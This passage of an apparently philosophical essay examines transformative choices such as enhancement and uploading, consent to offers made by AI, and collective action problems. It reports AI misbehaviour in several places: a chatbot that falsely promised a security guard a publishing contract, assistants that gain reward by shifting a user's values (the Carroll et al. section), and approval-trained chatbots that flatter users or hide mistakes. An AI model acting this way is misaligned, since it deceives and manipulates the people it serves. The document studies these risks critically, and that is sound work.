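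Resoluteness is harder to defend in Gandhi's case. At 95 percent he can see that the original Gandhi would want him to stop, but he no longer fully shares the concern behind the plan. He won't regret continuing either, so Bratman's advice about regret doesn't restrain him. Quinn holds that a reasonable plan still binds us if we correctly foresaw all the later facts when we made it, including what we would later prefer. The original Gandhi's plan meets that condition, but the Gandhi at 95 percent may have no reason to accept Quinn's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if a transformation fragments someone enough, they may have no lasting concerns to answer to, and inconsistent choices may then be inevitable.

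The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman think a plan may not be necessary. Someone who has to write a memo can browse the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but she can't do that all day. She has to stop in good time, even though one more second of browsing would be slightly better at that moment, but she doesn't need to choose the exact moment in advance. That seems a sensible way to protect a vague goal such as remaining a loving mother, provided the woman's idea of a loving mother stays the same. If the enhancements gradually lower her standard, she may believe she has stopped in good time when she has stopped much too late.

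### Tying oneself to the mast

If a person can't trust her later selves to keep to the plan, she can try to force them. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begged to be let go. In Alexander's example, Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and have the friend destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill.

Alexander calls this kind of limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on obvious points even without a strong reason to prefer them. Alexander stops playing a computer game at midnight because midnight is an obvious place to stop. Ten more minutes would do him no harm, but if he allowed himself those, he would probably play all night. The best time to set the fence is before the first step, because the Gandhi at 95 percent would also want a fence but would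 put it at 90.

The woman's problem is harder than Odysseus's because her old values may never return. His returned as soon as the ship had passed the Sirens, and he could then thank his crew for restraining him. A penalty also works only if it threatens something she will still care about later. If she pledges her garden, the threat will weaken as she loses interest in gardening, which is one of the changes she was worried about.

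She could instead sign a contract that forbids the clinic to enhance her more than five times. This would work whatever she came to want, as long as the clinic honored it and she couldn't find a way around it, but each enhancement would make her better at finding one. Signing would also be an irreversible choice, and it would give up an option that might prove valuable. After five steps she might have learned that a sixth would be good even by her original values, and the contract would bind her whether she had learned something or her values had just drifted. She could let her husband release her from it, as the young Russian nobleman did with his wife, but his judgment would then matter as much as her own. Even if all this worked, it would only limit what she did, without restoring anything she had stopped caring about.

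### Waiting too long

These arguments favor caution, but people can also be too cautious. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, tested this with a website for people struggling with a decision. Each visitor chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and a computer tossed a coin. In most cases, heads meant making the change and tails meant leaving things alone for at least two months. Levitt counted 22,511 usable tosses in about a year and surveyed participants two and six months later. About 30 percent of participants also named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

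Surprisingly, many people followed the coin toss. On important questions, those who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. Levitt compared heads with tails because the coin had sorted people at random, whereas people who changed and people who didn't differ in many other ways. He divided the difference in happiness between heads and tails by the difference in how often they made the change, and estimated that an important change raised happiness six months later by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The raw gap between heads and tails must have been only about a quarter of a point, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4. Levitt found no clear effect after two months, and none at either date for minor decisions such as whether to dye one's hair.

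On the usual theory, people who can't decide between two options should on average be equally happy with either. Levitt's results suggest that they are too inclined to leave things as they are. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), an announcement from the journal's publisher, he recommends that people who can't decide choose the change.

There are good reasons to be careful with that advice. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were already fans of Levitt's work. Only 8,159 surveys came back at six months. People who obeyed the coin were more likely to reply, and Levitt estimates that this difference may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if they had got heads, which would have been the most damaging bias. The working paper,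 *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), calls the results "merely suggestive".

We can also learn little from the study about transformative choices. The strongest results were for quitting a job and ending a relationship. Someone who quits and regrets it can look for another job, and she will probably judge her decision by much the same values as before. Having a child was the closest thing on the list to a transformative experience, and Levitt found that it had no clear effect on happiness. But six months is too soon to tell, since hardly anyone who decided to conceive because of the coin could have had a baby by then.

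The woman therefore shouldn't accept the enhancement just because she can't decide. In the earlier example, accepting would give her 20 when she could have had 55. But the study gives her reason to distrust her hesitation, because she might keep putting off the decision for years after she has learned all she is going to learn. Before waiting, she could write down what she hopes to find out and set a date for deciding even if she hasn't found it out.

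### When there is no time to wait

Someone who is dying loses much more by waiting. If death counts as 0 and the healthy woman's present life as 100, the same gains and losses as before mean that a good enhancement gives her a life worth 200 and a bad one gives her a life worth 0, the same as death. If she accepts now, she can expect 120. If she first learns which one she would get, she can expect 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160, so the information is worth 40.

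For a patient with a week to live, whom the enhancement would also cure, refusing is worth only 5. Accepting now is still worth 120, and learning the truth first is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 5 = 122. Option value comes from protecting what a person already has, and he has very little left, so the information is worth only 2. He would lose 5 by waiting, so he should accept at once, even if he were certain to survive the delay.

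Someone with a few years to live is in between. If refusing is worth 50 to her, she can expect 140 by learning the truth first, or 135 after subtracting 5 for the delay, compared with 120 by deciding now. But she might die before the answer arrives. If we ignore whatever she would enjoy in the meantime, waiting becomes the worse choice once her chance of dying first exceeds about 11 percent.

All this changes if the bad outcome could be much worse than death, say −500. Accepting now would then be worth 120 − 200 = −80, and he should refuse unless he can find out more. The information would be worth 117 to him, far more than it was to the healthy woman, but he has only a week to get it. He could have his brain preserved and let other people go first, if preservation works. But he couldn't read their reports, so before he died he would have to choose someone to read them and decide whether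 to wake him.

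## Consent to an offer made by an AI

A patient who asks someone else to decide when to wake him consents in advance to a life that nobody could describe to him. The forty-year-old woman would be consenting to something similar, and the AI making the offer might know her better than any doctor does.

In medicine, a patient's consent usually counts as valid if she has the relevant information, is competent to decide and decides voluntarily. A surgeon doesn't have valid consent if he hides the risks, operates on someone too confused to follow the explanation, or threatens a patient into signing. The AI does none of these things, but its offer still makes each condition somewhat harder to meet.

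The AI can tell the woman how often the procedure has worked and what could go wrong but, if Paul is right, not what her new life would be like. Ordinary consent doesn't require that. People can validly agree to an amputation without knowing what it is like to lose a leg, as long as the doctor tells them what is known and what isn't. By that standard, the woman can consent to the procedure if the AI tells her it is a gamble. The change in her values is harder to deal with. If the procedure would make her happy by changing what she wants, "You will be very happy" is less informative than it sounds, and the AI would also have to tell her that it would change what she wants.

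A person who can understand the AI's offer, reason about it and say what she has decided is competent by the usual tests. Doctors also ask whether a patient appreciates what a treatment would mean for her own life, and nobody could fully appreciate that about a change like this one. That doesn't make her incompetent, because people can consent to becoming parents without fully appreciating what it will mean for them.

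Voluntariness is the hardest condition of consent for this offer to meet. Even if nobody threatens the woman and we set aside any pressure from neighbors who have already accepted, the AI can influence her decision. It chooses when to raise the subject, which facts to mention first and what to compare the new life with, perhaps after years of daily conversation with her. Once she accepts, she might be unable to go back, or might no longer want to, whereas a volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw her consent by leaving.

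### Asking her afterwards

Another approach is to ask whether she would approve afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test like this for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others, such as listing the healthy dishes first in a cafeteria. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that a nudge passes the "as judged by themselves" test if the person would be glad of it afterwards, having considered all the evidence without the usual biases. She must be glad of the nudge itself as well as the choice, which protects people who would rather make their own mistakes.

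Paul and Sunstein later objected that a nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers to remain child-free, but knows that if he adopted he would love the child and prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad it had. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) has the government use subliminal messages and emotional blackmail instead. When it tells him what it did, he is still glad, because otherwise he would never have had this child.

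A man who would be glad to have accepted a change to his values would also have been glad to refuse it, since he would then have kept his present values. His approval afterwards would therefore support whichever option he took. A woman considering enhancement is in the same position, since she would probably prefer whichever life she ended up with. An AI could truthfully tell her that everyone who accepted is glad, and that everyone who refused is glad too.

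Perhaps we should also ask people beforehand. The man who wants to stay child-free would object, so the nudge would fail the test. But Pettigrew describes a second man for whom asking both before and after gives the wrong answer.

| Case | When he judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before choosing, or later if he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
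| Unhappy parent | Before choosing, or later if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after he adopts, so a nudge towards it passes whether we judge it by his earlier or his later preferences. But the nudge leaves him with a life he rates at 12. If he had not adopted, he would have rated his life at 120, though he would have slightly regretted not having a child.

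### Pettigrew's test

Pettigrew still requires approval at both times, but he counts a person as approving an option if it scores higher on the weighted average of present and later selves that he recommends for personal decisions. Suppose each man gives his present self three quarters of the weight. For the happy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. If he later gives three quarters of the weight to the self he has become, adopting scores 98, so the nudge is legitimate. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is not legitimate.

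This result is surprising because Pettigrew first presents the happy parent as someone it seems wrong to nudge. The later self loves parenthood so much that any weight above one thirtieth is enough to produce it. The test therefore has the same weakness as his rule for personal decisions. An AI that designed the woman's later self could get the verdict it wanted by making her love parenthood more.

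Pettigrew thinks the test is hard to pass, because a government would have to know what weights people give to their different selves. It could look for clues in what they say and how they have chosen before. Someone who says she doesn't recognize herself in the parent she would become probably gives that parent little weight. Many people have never settled on any weights, and Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence of what weights they would have chosen. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools.

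Pettigrew's objection applies to any actor with great power over people's lives, and so perhaps to a company whose AI advises millions of them. But an assistant that had talked to the woman every day for years would have much better evidence of her weights than a government does, so it might easily meet a standard that Pettigrew considers hard to meet.

### Whose autonomy the AI should respect

Requiring the AI to respect her autonomy is less simple than it may seem. Autonomy is roughly being the author of one's own life, and many philosophers think it requires that a person would endorse her desires if she reflected on them. Pettigrew asks when she has to endorse them. If endorsing them while she has them is enough, an addict who is content with his addiction is autonomous, and so is the man who no longer wants company after his visit to the clinic. If she has to endorse them in advance,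 many people whose values changed when they became parents are not autonomous.

Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her successive selves. Suppose the woman signs a contract that limits her to five enhancements, and later asks for a sixth. If the clinic enforced the contract, it might respect the autonomy of the person who planned her life, but it would take an option away from the self who is now asking. Pettigrew says he has no solution, so a clinic told to respect its patients' autonomy would still not know whether to give her the sixth enhancement.

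### Drifting into a decision

So far we have assumed that the woman decides at a particular moment. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways people enter a new life, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) adapts them to AI. Someone *opts* when she knowingly faces a transformative and often irreversible choice, aware of the life she is giving up. She *converts* when coercion overrides her agency and moves her into a new outlook. She *drifts* when small steps commit her to a new life before she realizes it. None of these terms implies that the new life is good or bad, since a person can drift into a happy career or opt for a miserable one.

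Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. Suppose the woman asks her assistant how to be less tired at work. It recommends a minor implant, then a memory enhancement that complements it, and so on, always ranking the next step as the best for someone like her. She agrees every time, and on record she has made a series of free choices. But she has never asked herself whether she wants to become the person she is turning into. Accurate forecasts might make this worse, because a 95 percent chance of success can make the matter seem settled before she has considered what would count as success.

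Ji's own examples are less convincing. In one, a security guard in Guangdong wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. We can learn little from this case about honest offers, because the chatbot's statements were false. In another example, a student chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, and AI then changes the entry-level jobs. That could happen to anyone who trains for a changing industry.

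Ji proposes three requirements for AI systems and the institutions that use them. *Existential honesty* means admitting what a prediction can't settle, which values a recommendation assumes, and which alternatives it makes harder to see. *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's circumstances. Someone with good doctors and well-informed friends can treat a recommendation as one opinion among several, while someone without them may have only the recommendation to rely on. *Counterfactual reparation* means recording the assumptions behind advice, letting people revisit their decisions, and helping them return to paths they gave up. Nobody can return from a destructive upload, so most of this would have to happen beforehand, by keeping the alternatives in view until the person commits.

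A good salesman can also lead people from one small purchase to the next, and Ji accepts that families, schools and markets have always shaped what people aim for. But Ji thinks AI is different because it can compress a slow process of trying things out into a quick one that already seems finished. This is a difference of degree, and Ji's paper is a conceptual argument with no data on how large the difference is. The argument still adds to what we know about framing, because tests such as Pettigrew's apply to a particular choice, and someone who drifts may never face the choice we would want to test.

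### Experiments on how AI affects people's choices

The first person to be uploaded could not talk to anyone who had already done it, but an AI could simulate someone who had. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with more ordinary decisions. They recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28 who were each unsure about a decision, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. Their system aged a photograph of the participant by 30 years and copied the participant's voice, and a language model played an older self who had taken one of the options. Participants talked to one, two or three of these older selves for about seven to ten minutes, while a control group only thought about the decision.

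Of the 38 people who met only the self who had taken option A, 7 switched to A, compared with 3 of 37 in the control group. Among those who met only the self who had taken option B, about 15 percent switched to B, compared with about 5 percent of the control group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these effects significant in their abstract, but the p-values were 0.068 and 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The other results were clearer. When people met both selves, 13 of 38 changed their minds, compared with 4 of 37 in the control group. Another group met both selves and a third, who had taken an option devised by the language model, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering instead of a doctor or an engineer. Eight of those 40 people chose the new option, while one person in the control group moved to a third option. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody suggested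 a third option to the control group.

The study measured only what people said they would do immediately afterwards. It also can't show whether the aged face and copied voice worked better than a written description would have. But the researchers had designed the system to describe how each path could turn out well. The woman might take a contented older self's account as the kind of testimony that Dougherty and his co-authors would tell her to trust, although nobody has lived the life it describes.

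An AI might also influence her without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about it. The researchers told the chatbots to help people reason but never to recommend an action or argue for particular values.

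People who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal goals, relative to social ones, than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and came mainly from values such as achievement. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction. By the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. People typically spent about six minutes on that last part of the study, so the shift had faded within minutes.

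A shift that brief would hardly affect what the woman decided next month, but it could affect a form she signed at the end of the conversation. A simple precaution would be to take her answer on another day. She also shouldn't rely on her impression of the AI, because participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their values moved. However, the dilemmas in the study were other people's, and Rahman and colleagues did not score whether the advice became more self-interested. Those who talked to a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the task, and the extra thinking might explain some of the shift. Nobody discussed the dilemma with another person, so we can't tell whether a friend would have had the same effect.

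In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people reason differently when they think an AI has predicted their choice. Their four studies, with 1,305 people, used versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants saw two boxes and could take both or only the second. The first box contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both always paid $1 more. But someone who believes that the AI can foresee her choice may expect the second box to contain $3 only if she takes it alone.

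In the first two studies, 41 to 45 percent of people left the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15 to 26 percent when they thought a random device had filled the box. Across the studies combined, believing in the AI's prediction made the odds of leaving the dollar 3.39 times as high. No AI had predicted anything, and the researchers had said nothing about how accurate the AI was supposed to be.

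People didn't know the prediction when they chose, so this doesn't show that they do whatever an AI predicts. Leaving the dollar wasn't necessarily irrational either, because some decision theorists would also leave it if the predictor were reliable. In a repeated version of the game, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, and they gradually came to do so. Naito and Shirado describe this version as self-fulfilling. But the prediction also meant that the second box was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing. People could have learned to take both without believing in the AI. More surprisingly, 31 percent still left the dollar in the fifth round.

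In another of the studies, which compared AI with human experts, 303 people considered imaginary situations, such as a job interview. They gave up the guaranteed benefit in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent with a prediction by AI and 36.6 percent with one by a human expert. In this respect, AI seems to influence people as human experts do, but less strongly. Ji could reply that no human expert talks to millions of people every day, or to the same person every evening for years. But none of these experiments lasted long enough to detect drift.

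*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in December 2025. Language models screened and rated them for the potential to distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or take over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. A conversation about whether to be enhanced would probably be more like one about relationships and lifestyle.

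Most of these figures measure what could have happened. Doctors could also override their patients' judgment, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but most don't. Some users did send personal messages that Claude had written and then regret it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018 percent of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. They found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, the danger that matters most to the woman. This would also be the hardest to see in a transcript, because the person might sincerely agree with her new judgment.

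Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems. Companies that use people's approval to train AI may therefore be training it to have more such conversations.

### An assistant whose actions change what its user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines that problem mathematically. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

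Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for everything about a person that affects how she judges things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The AI's goal becomes:

Maximize the expected value of Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, aₜ is the AI's action, and R_θ is the score that a person in condition θ would give the step. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use.

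In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first theory at −100, but seeing it would make him a conspiracy theorist, who would score each later one at 100. If Bob scores every step by the values he has at the time, three conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI should show them to him. The mathematics alone doesn't show that this is bad, because the numbers could be exactly the same if the AI were introducing Bob to music he would come to love.

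Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an assistant could follow:

| Standard | Whose values score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The AI resists later changes of mind, and may still lead her into a life she hates |
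| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Even good influence is forbidden |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Quick influence is still allowed, and the AI is less useful |
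| Privileged | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those she could come to have; none may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

The real-time standard would be dangerous for the woman. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which an AI can change someone's values once and permanently. They prove that an AI that looks far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the original could ever be. The woman rates her present life at 10 and would rate the enhanced one at 15. Making the AI short-sighted rules out slow persuasion but still allows clickbait, which attracts people at once and disappoints them later.

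The final standard makes later endorsement an AI's goal. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this, because people rate an answer after they have read it. A chatbot can therefore earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding a mistake.

Under the initial standard, the AI gains nothing by giving her values that are easier to satisfy, but it may still act against the values she comes to hold. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An assistant that follows his initial values encourages him to write, and continues to do so after he has changed, although he now scores every further step at −10. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first preferences might also hold him back by continuing to encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he arrived with.

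The strictest standards prevent this by ruling out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. Under the constrained standard, an assistant can't help a patient change his outlook unless he would have changed it anyway. The last standard allows influence that every possible version of the person would accept, and such cases exist. But Bob's present self objects to conspiracy theories, so the AI must leave him alone. The child-free man's present self objects to adopting, so the AI could not encourage him to adopt, even though he would come to rate parenthood at 128. The AI also could not enhance the woman as long as she rates the result below her present life.

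Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct standard. They are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. That seems fair for everyday advice, where a friend can notice a mistake and try to correct it, but it is less reassuring when the help is an irreversible procedure.

### Proposals for governing the change

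Some researchers now want AI to manage changes in people's values instead of ignoring or preventing them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as governing how values form over a long time, and want to keep each user's changing preferences coherent and grounded. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind extend this idea to groups and simulate people who each have a personal assistant.

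In one model, an assistant keeps a record of its user's values. At each step, the record moves towards her current values, but her values also move towards the record because she relies on the assistant, which reflects it. Suppose her position on a question has moved from 0 to 10 while the record is still at 0. If the record moves a tenth of the way towards her and she moves three tenths of the way towards it, she ends the step at 7 and the record at 1. She has lost almost a third of her change of mind, although nobody tried to talk her out of it.

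Tomašev and colleagues warn that strong, unchanging alignment can trap people in old values while the world changes. In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user and her assistant can drift out of touch with society together. The researchers recommend assistants that adapt instead. But their model measures success partly by how well values fit current social conditions, so it favors adaptation almost by definition. They acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, which the model can't capture.

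An assistant that keeps updating its record of a user's values might suit someone whose values change slowly for good reasons. But after an enhancement, it would soon serve the woman's new values, whether or not she had been right to accept them. If its record moved halfway towards her new values at each step, less than a tenth of her old values would remain after four steps. By then it would be a poor judge of whether the woman who first asked for its advice would have wanted the next enhancement.

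## When each person's free choice leaves everyone worse off

Suppose the AI has overcome all of those difficulties. The woman of forty understands what enhancement would do to her, nobody has steered her towards it, and she wants it. Her consent gives the clinic permission to change her. But a colleague may miss a promotion because of her enhancement, and nobody has asked him. If he later accepts enhancement too, he will be consenting to what it does to him, not to the effects of hers. Even if a hundred people each signed a valid consent form, each enhancement would affect ninety-nine people who hadn't consented to it.

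We don't usually object to a choice just because it leaves someone else worse off without their consent. Most people think a baker may open a village's second bakery, even though it harms the first baker, who never agreed to it. But even if a hundred people each sign a valid consent form, we can't infer that the hundred are better off.

### A game in which everyone accepts

Imagine a town of 100 people where enhancement is worth 3 to anyone who has it. Enhancement also makes life worse for everyone in town, enhanced or not, perhaps because work becomes more competitive or old friends stop understanding one another. If *s* is the share of people who are enhanced, each person loses 5*s*, so an enhanced person gets 3 − 5*s* and an unenhanced person gets −5*s*.

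When one more person accepts, the share rises by a hundredth and everyone, including her, loses 0.05. Her net gain is 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 however many others have accepted, so each person does best by accepting. But if all 100 accept, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2, whereas each would have had 0 if all had refused.

| Number enhanced | Each enhanced person gets | Each unenhanced person gets | Average for the town |
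|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.95 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| 60 | 0 | −3 | −1.2 |
| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 | −1.98 |
| 100 | −2 | – | −2 |

The first person to accept does very well. By the time 60 have accepted, the enhanced are only as well off as they were at the start, but each of the other 40 would still gain 2.95 by accepting. This is a collective action problem, in which each person does best by an act that leaves everyone worse off when all do it. Game theorists call the two-person version a prisoner's dilemma. Universal enhancement is also Pareto-worse, meaning everyone prefers some other available outcome.

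Each acceptance does the town 5 units of harm in total. The person who accepts bears 0.05 of this and her neighbors bear the other 4.95, but each neighbor loses so little that he might not notice, so she might think she has harmed nobody. Gyngell and Douglas (2014), in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, answer this kind of excuse with an example from Parfit, in which 1,000 people each press a button. No single press makes a perceptible difference to the victim's pain, but together they amount to torture. Gyngell and Douglas think a government could surely stop some or all of the 1,000 from pressing. Enhancement isn't torture, and the woman has a much better reason to accept than anyone has to press the button, but the example shows that a harm can be serious even when each person's contribution to it is small.

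### A game that can end in two ways

Unlike in the first game, where everyone wants to be enhanced, nobody in the second game would want it if others didn't have it. Enhancement here lowers each user's payoff by 1, perhaps because of the surgery and months of recovery, and brings no benefit in itself. But as more people accept, schools and employers adapt to them, and life gets harder for everyone else. An unenhanced person loses 4 times the share of people who are enhanced.

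If nobody else accepts, the woman gets 0 by refusing and −1 by accepting, so she should refuse. If all 99 others accept, she gets −3.96 by refusing and −1 by accepting, so she should accept. The two options are equal when 25 others accept. With fewer than 25 she should refuse, and with more she should accept. Universal refusal and universal acceptance are therefore both stable, because anyone who deviated alone would be worse off. Everyone prefers universal refusal, which gives them 0 instead of −1.

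The earlier story, in which everyone uploaded because everyone else had, was a game of this kind. Some ordinary purchases resemble it. A heavy car, for example, makes the roads more dangerous mainly for people in light ones. *Negative Externalities, Competition, and Consumer Choice* (Nagler, 2010) studies products that harm people who don't buy them more than people who do. The game leaves out prices, which can complicate the result. Sales of such a product may even fall as the harm it does increases.

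A town in the worse state may be able to leave it. The economists Heal and Kunreuther show that when one stable outcome is better for everyone, it can be possible to tip people into it from a worse one. If 75 of the 100 enhanced people gave up their enhancements together, the other 25 would want to follow. But if the enhancements are irreversible, the town can tip only toward the worse state. Even if people accept only occasionally, out of curiosity or by mistake, the number who are enhanced never falls. At one a year, it would reach 26 after 26 years, and everyone else would then have a reason to accept.

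The last person to accept chooses between −1 and −3.96. Nobody has threatened her, and the clinic has told her the truth. The philosopher Robert Nozick would call her choice voluntary. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a person's choice is still voluntary when other people's actions limit her options, as long as they had a right to act as they did. His example is a group of men and women who marry one another in order of attractiveness. The last two can only marry each other or stay single, but no one has wronged them.

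That is a reasonable account of who is to blame. The woman can't accuse her neighbors of forcing her, since each of them had as much right to be enhanced as she has. But whether she is glad that enhancement exists is a separate question. By accepting, she shows only that she prefers being enhanced to being the one person in town who isn't. Someone who accepted when nobody else had would have signed the same form at the clinic, but she would have shown that she preferred enhancement to ordinary life.

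### How one person can decide for a hundred

People differ in how readily they would accept enhancement. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains why those differences matter. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must do something before its benefits to her outweigh its drawbacks and she does it too.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody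 else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people are like from what a crowd does.

We can get the same result in the second game by varying how much each person loses by being enhanced. The first person loses nothing, the second 0.04, the third 0.08, and so on up to 3.96 for the last. Each accepts as soon as they would lose at least as much by refusing. Once the first person accepts, everyone else loses 0.04 by refusing, so the second person accepts too. Eventually all 100 are enhanced and lose an average of 1.98 each. If the second person had stood to lose 0.08 by being enhanced, like the third, only the first would have accepted, and the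 others would have lost 0.04 each.

In that second town, an AI trained to get people to accept would need to win over only one more person, which it could do honestly by offering a discount of 0.04. The people who start the process are best placed to prevent the outcome, but they have little reason to try because they lose the least from it. The first loses nothing, while the last loses 3.96.

Granovetter gives a general rule for where such a process stops. If *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower, then:

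*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

If 60 percent have joined, for example, the next round will include everyone whose threshold is 60 percent or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody else's threshold has been reached. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the number at which the two options were equal in the second game. By this rule, the process stops at about 4 people if the standard deviation is 12, but virtually everyone joins if it is 13. As Macy and Evtushenko note, Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. A survey that measured only average interest in enhancement would give the same result in both towns.

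### Small decisions and a closed railway

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn called a similar gap between choices and outcomes the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so people often drove, flew or took the bus instead. Each traveler was deciding only how to make a particular trip, but together their choices left the railway with too little income to continue. It closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters.

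Kahn claims more generally that if 100 customers each choose *x*, and the market responds with a large change *X*, the same customers would not necessarily have voted for *X*. He thought they could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. The claim is correct, but the commuters' dismay is weak evidence that closing the line was a mistake, because they could be dismayed without having to pay for the train. Someone who drives all summer may value having a train available in a snowstorm, which is a kind of option value. Closing the line was a mistake only if people would together have paid more to keep that option than the line cost to run.

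Ordinary human life also depends on other people taking part in it. Schools that teach at an ordinary pace and jobs that an unenhanced person can do exist because enough people need them. An enhanced woman might be glad that they still exist, perhaps for her children's sake, but each person who accepts enhancement makes them a little harder to keep going. Unlike Ithaca's railway, which could in principle have reopened, a town of ordinary people could not be restored once its residents had become uploads.

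### The genetic supermarket

Philosophers first discussed these problems in detail when writing about children's genes. In a footnote to the same 1974 book, Nozick suggested a "genetic supermarket" that would meet prospective parents' specifications, within certain moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that it "involves no centralized decision fixing the future of human type(s)". But in both games the town's future gets fixed without a centralized decision.

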